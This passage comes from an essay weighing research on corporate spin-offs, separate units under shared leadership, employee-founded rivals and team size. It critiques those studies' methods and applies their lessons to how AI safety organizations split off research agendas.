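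A serious objection to this line of work is that whatever leads a company to split, such as a new strategy, may also improve its investment decisions. Tobin's *q* is also a noisy measure of investment opportunities. Çolak and Whited (2007), in *Spin-offs, Divestitures, and Conglomerate Investment*, allowed for both problems and found no evidence that investment became more efficient. Feldman's later study dealt with part of the objection by matching companies on their recorded characteristics, but matching can't account for unrecorded factors such as a change of mind in the boardroom.

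Leaders may soon put any attention freed by a spin-off into new work. *Make Room! Make Room! A Note on Sequential Spinoffs and Acquisitions* suggests that some companies spin off one business and then buy another partly to make better use of their managers' attention. FAR.AI and Rethink Priorities did something similar when they started new work close to what they had just spun out.

### A separate unit under shared leadership

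A host can also give a new agenda its own staff and procedures while keeping it under the same senior leaders. In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) argued that established companies should develop radically new products this way. The new unit can hire different people and work at its own pace, but its head sits on the senior team with the head of the existing business. That team settles disputes over money and decides what the units should share.

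They examined 35 attempts to launch a breakthrough product or service, made by 15 business units in nine industries.

| Structure | Attempts | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work divided among existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| Team outside the normal hierarchy, with little support from senior managers | 4 | None |
| Separate unit under shared senior leadership | 15 | More than 90% |

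Eight of the attempts switched from another structure to a separate unit with shared leadership, and seven of them did much better afterwards. One of the article's examples is the newspaper *USA Today*, whose website at first ran almost independently and got little help from the newsroom. The publisher later kept the website's separate staff but tied its leadership more closely to the newspaper's, and made executives' bonuses depend on the results of the whole company.

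The success rates look almost too good, and the sample is small. O'Reilly and Tushman chose the cases, classified the structures and judged the results themselves. Companies may also be more likely to give a separate unit and a place in senior management to projects they already believe in. Four failures in four cases are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%. None of the four structures was a legally separate organization, so the study cannot show that a separate unit works better than a spin-out.

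ARC Evals had something close to this structure before it left ARC. It may be the best choice for a host whose agendas only need different operations, because it keeps one board and one payroll and makes it easier to move staff if an agenda fails. But it requires senior leaders who understand both agendas, and few people do. It also does little to resolve conflicts of interest, since one person is still responsible for both teams.

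### Employees who leave to found rivals

Many new companies begin when employees leave without their employer's help or approval. Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs*, proposed that disagreement often causes this. In their model, people in a company receive different information about which strategy will succeed. Most disagreements are too small to be worth acting on. An employee leaves if they become convinced that the leaders are wrong and if the expected gain from another strategy exceeds the cost of starting a company.

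Klepper and Thompson drew on histories of industries including cars, semiconductors and lasers. In Klepper's earlier census of American carmakers, employees of existing car companies had founded 145 of the 725 entrants. Successful companies tended to produce more of these start-ups, and departures often followed a takeover or a change of chief executive. Klepper and Thompson's model explains these patterns well, but they built it to fit patterns researchers already knew. Employees may also leave good companies simply because they have learned a lot there. Histories of founders omit the people who disagreed just as strongly and stayed.

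The theory fits the account of Epoch AI's director, who said that staff left to found Apollo and Mechanize because they held very different beliefs. It also implies that refusing a spin-out may not keep a researcher who is determined to pursue an agenda that the host rejects. The host should therefore compare a spin-out with the possibility of losing the researcher anyway, without an orderly transfer of data and contracts.

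Departures can hurt the organization left behind. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) followed Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and found that a firm became more likely to fail when members left to start a new one. *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used employment records from American legal services. High earners were less likely to leave, but those who did were more likely to go to a newly founded firm. Losing people to a newly founded firm hurt the old one more than losing them to an established competitor.

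Neither study can fully separate the effect of the departures from the effect of whatever trouble caused them. Law firms are also an extreme case, because clients often follow their lawyer and every client gained by one firm is lost to another. Two safety charities want much the same outcome, so the field doesn't lose work that moves between them. But it can lose the supervision that a senior researcher gave to colleagues who stayed.

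### Small and large research teams

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, asked whether the size of a team affects the kind of work it produces. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their measure depends on what later papers cite. Suppose that *a* later papers cite a given paper but none of the works in its reference list, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the works in its list. The paper's disruption score is then

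*D* = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

A paper's disruption score approaches 1 if everyone who cites it ignores the work that came before it. The score is negative if they always cite it together with its predecessors, which means the paper developed an existing line of work. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles in the ranking by disruption, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of this difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained simply by original people preferring small teams.

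The measure has since come under heavy criticism. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) pointed out in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that reference lists have grown longer, which pushes scores towards zero. For example, if *a* is 40, *b* is 20 and *c* is 140, the score is 0.1. If longer reference lists raise *c* to 340, the score falls to 0.05, although the paper is no less original. Teams have grown over the same decades, so part of the apparent effect of team size may be an effect of time. Wu and colleagues controlled for the year, which partly answers this objection.

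In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found a simpler error. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, *b* and *c* are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. They were disputing a different claim, that science has become less disruptive over time, but the error is in the measure that Wu and colleagues also used.

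Even if the finding is right, it is about the size of the team that writes a paper, not the size of the organization that employs its members. A host with 60 staff can let two theorists write a paper by themselves, and staff at a small charity can join a paper with 25 authors. The finding also doesn't imply that small teams are better. A theory group looking for a new idea may want disruption, but an evaluator often needs a large team to extend a test that others already trust.

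### What carries over to AI safety

Share prices reflect expected profits, but safety research may be valuable because nobody can profit from it. A charity has no shareholders to reward and no rival company that might buy it, so some of the reasons corporate spin-offs gain value don't apply. A second payroll department would also take up a much larger share of a small charity's budget than of a listed company's, so a gain in focus that justifies a spin-off for a company might not justify one for a charity.

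Both companies and charities choose when to split. Jones (2025), a student thesis, found that American companies were more likely to spin off a division when they were short of cash, and Boreiko and Murgia found that a new chief executive or the threat of a takeover often prompted a split. A comparison of organizations before and after a separation will therefore include the effects of these events too. The same problem arises in AI safety, where several teams left their hosts during a rapid rise in funding.

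The studies modestly support the prediction that separation helps agendas that need different operations. Investors have usually preferred separations of unrelated businesses, but the evidence that those businesses then perform better is disputed, and a separate unit under shared leadership might achieve much the same result. Industry codes measure differences between products, which only roughly indicate whether two research teams need different staff or security.

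The evidence is somewhat stronger for the prediction that separation hurts agendas that share key people. It comes mainly from the law firms, although those firms were competing for the same clients. A host and its former team can reduce the loss by letting a researcher advise both, as Paul Christiano did with METR for a time. Nazir and Chisti cite research suggesting that departing businesses do best when the parent stays moderately involved.

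None of these studies tested the prediction about credibility, because none measured whether outsiders gave a separated organization access or official work that they would have refused its parent. Some finance researchers have asked whether spin-offs help investors value a company, but helping an investor understand a division's accounts better is quite different from leading a government to trust an evaluator's findings.

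There is also no direct test of the prediction that a thin board or funding base does harm. Stock exchanges, analysts and the possibility of a takeover all put pressure on a newly listed company's managers, even when its directors are new. A newly independent charity has none of these, so the success of corporate spin-offs is weak evidence that it would be well supervised. Nazir and Chisti also report that shareholders' returns become more volatile after a spin-off, partly because the two businesses no longer offset each other's bad years. A charity with one agenda and one main donor similarly has little to offset a bad year.
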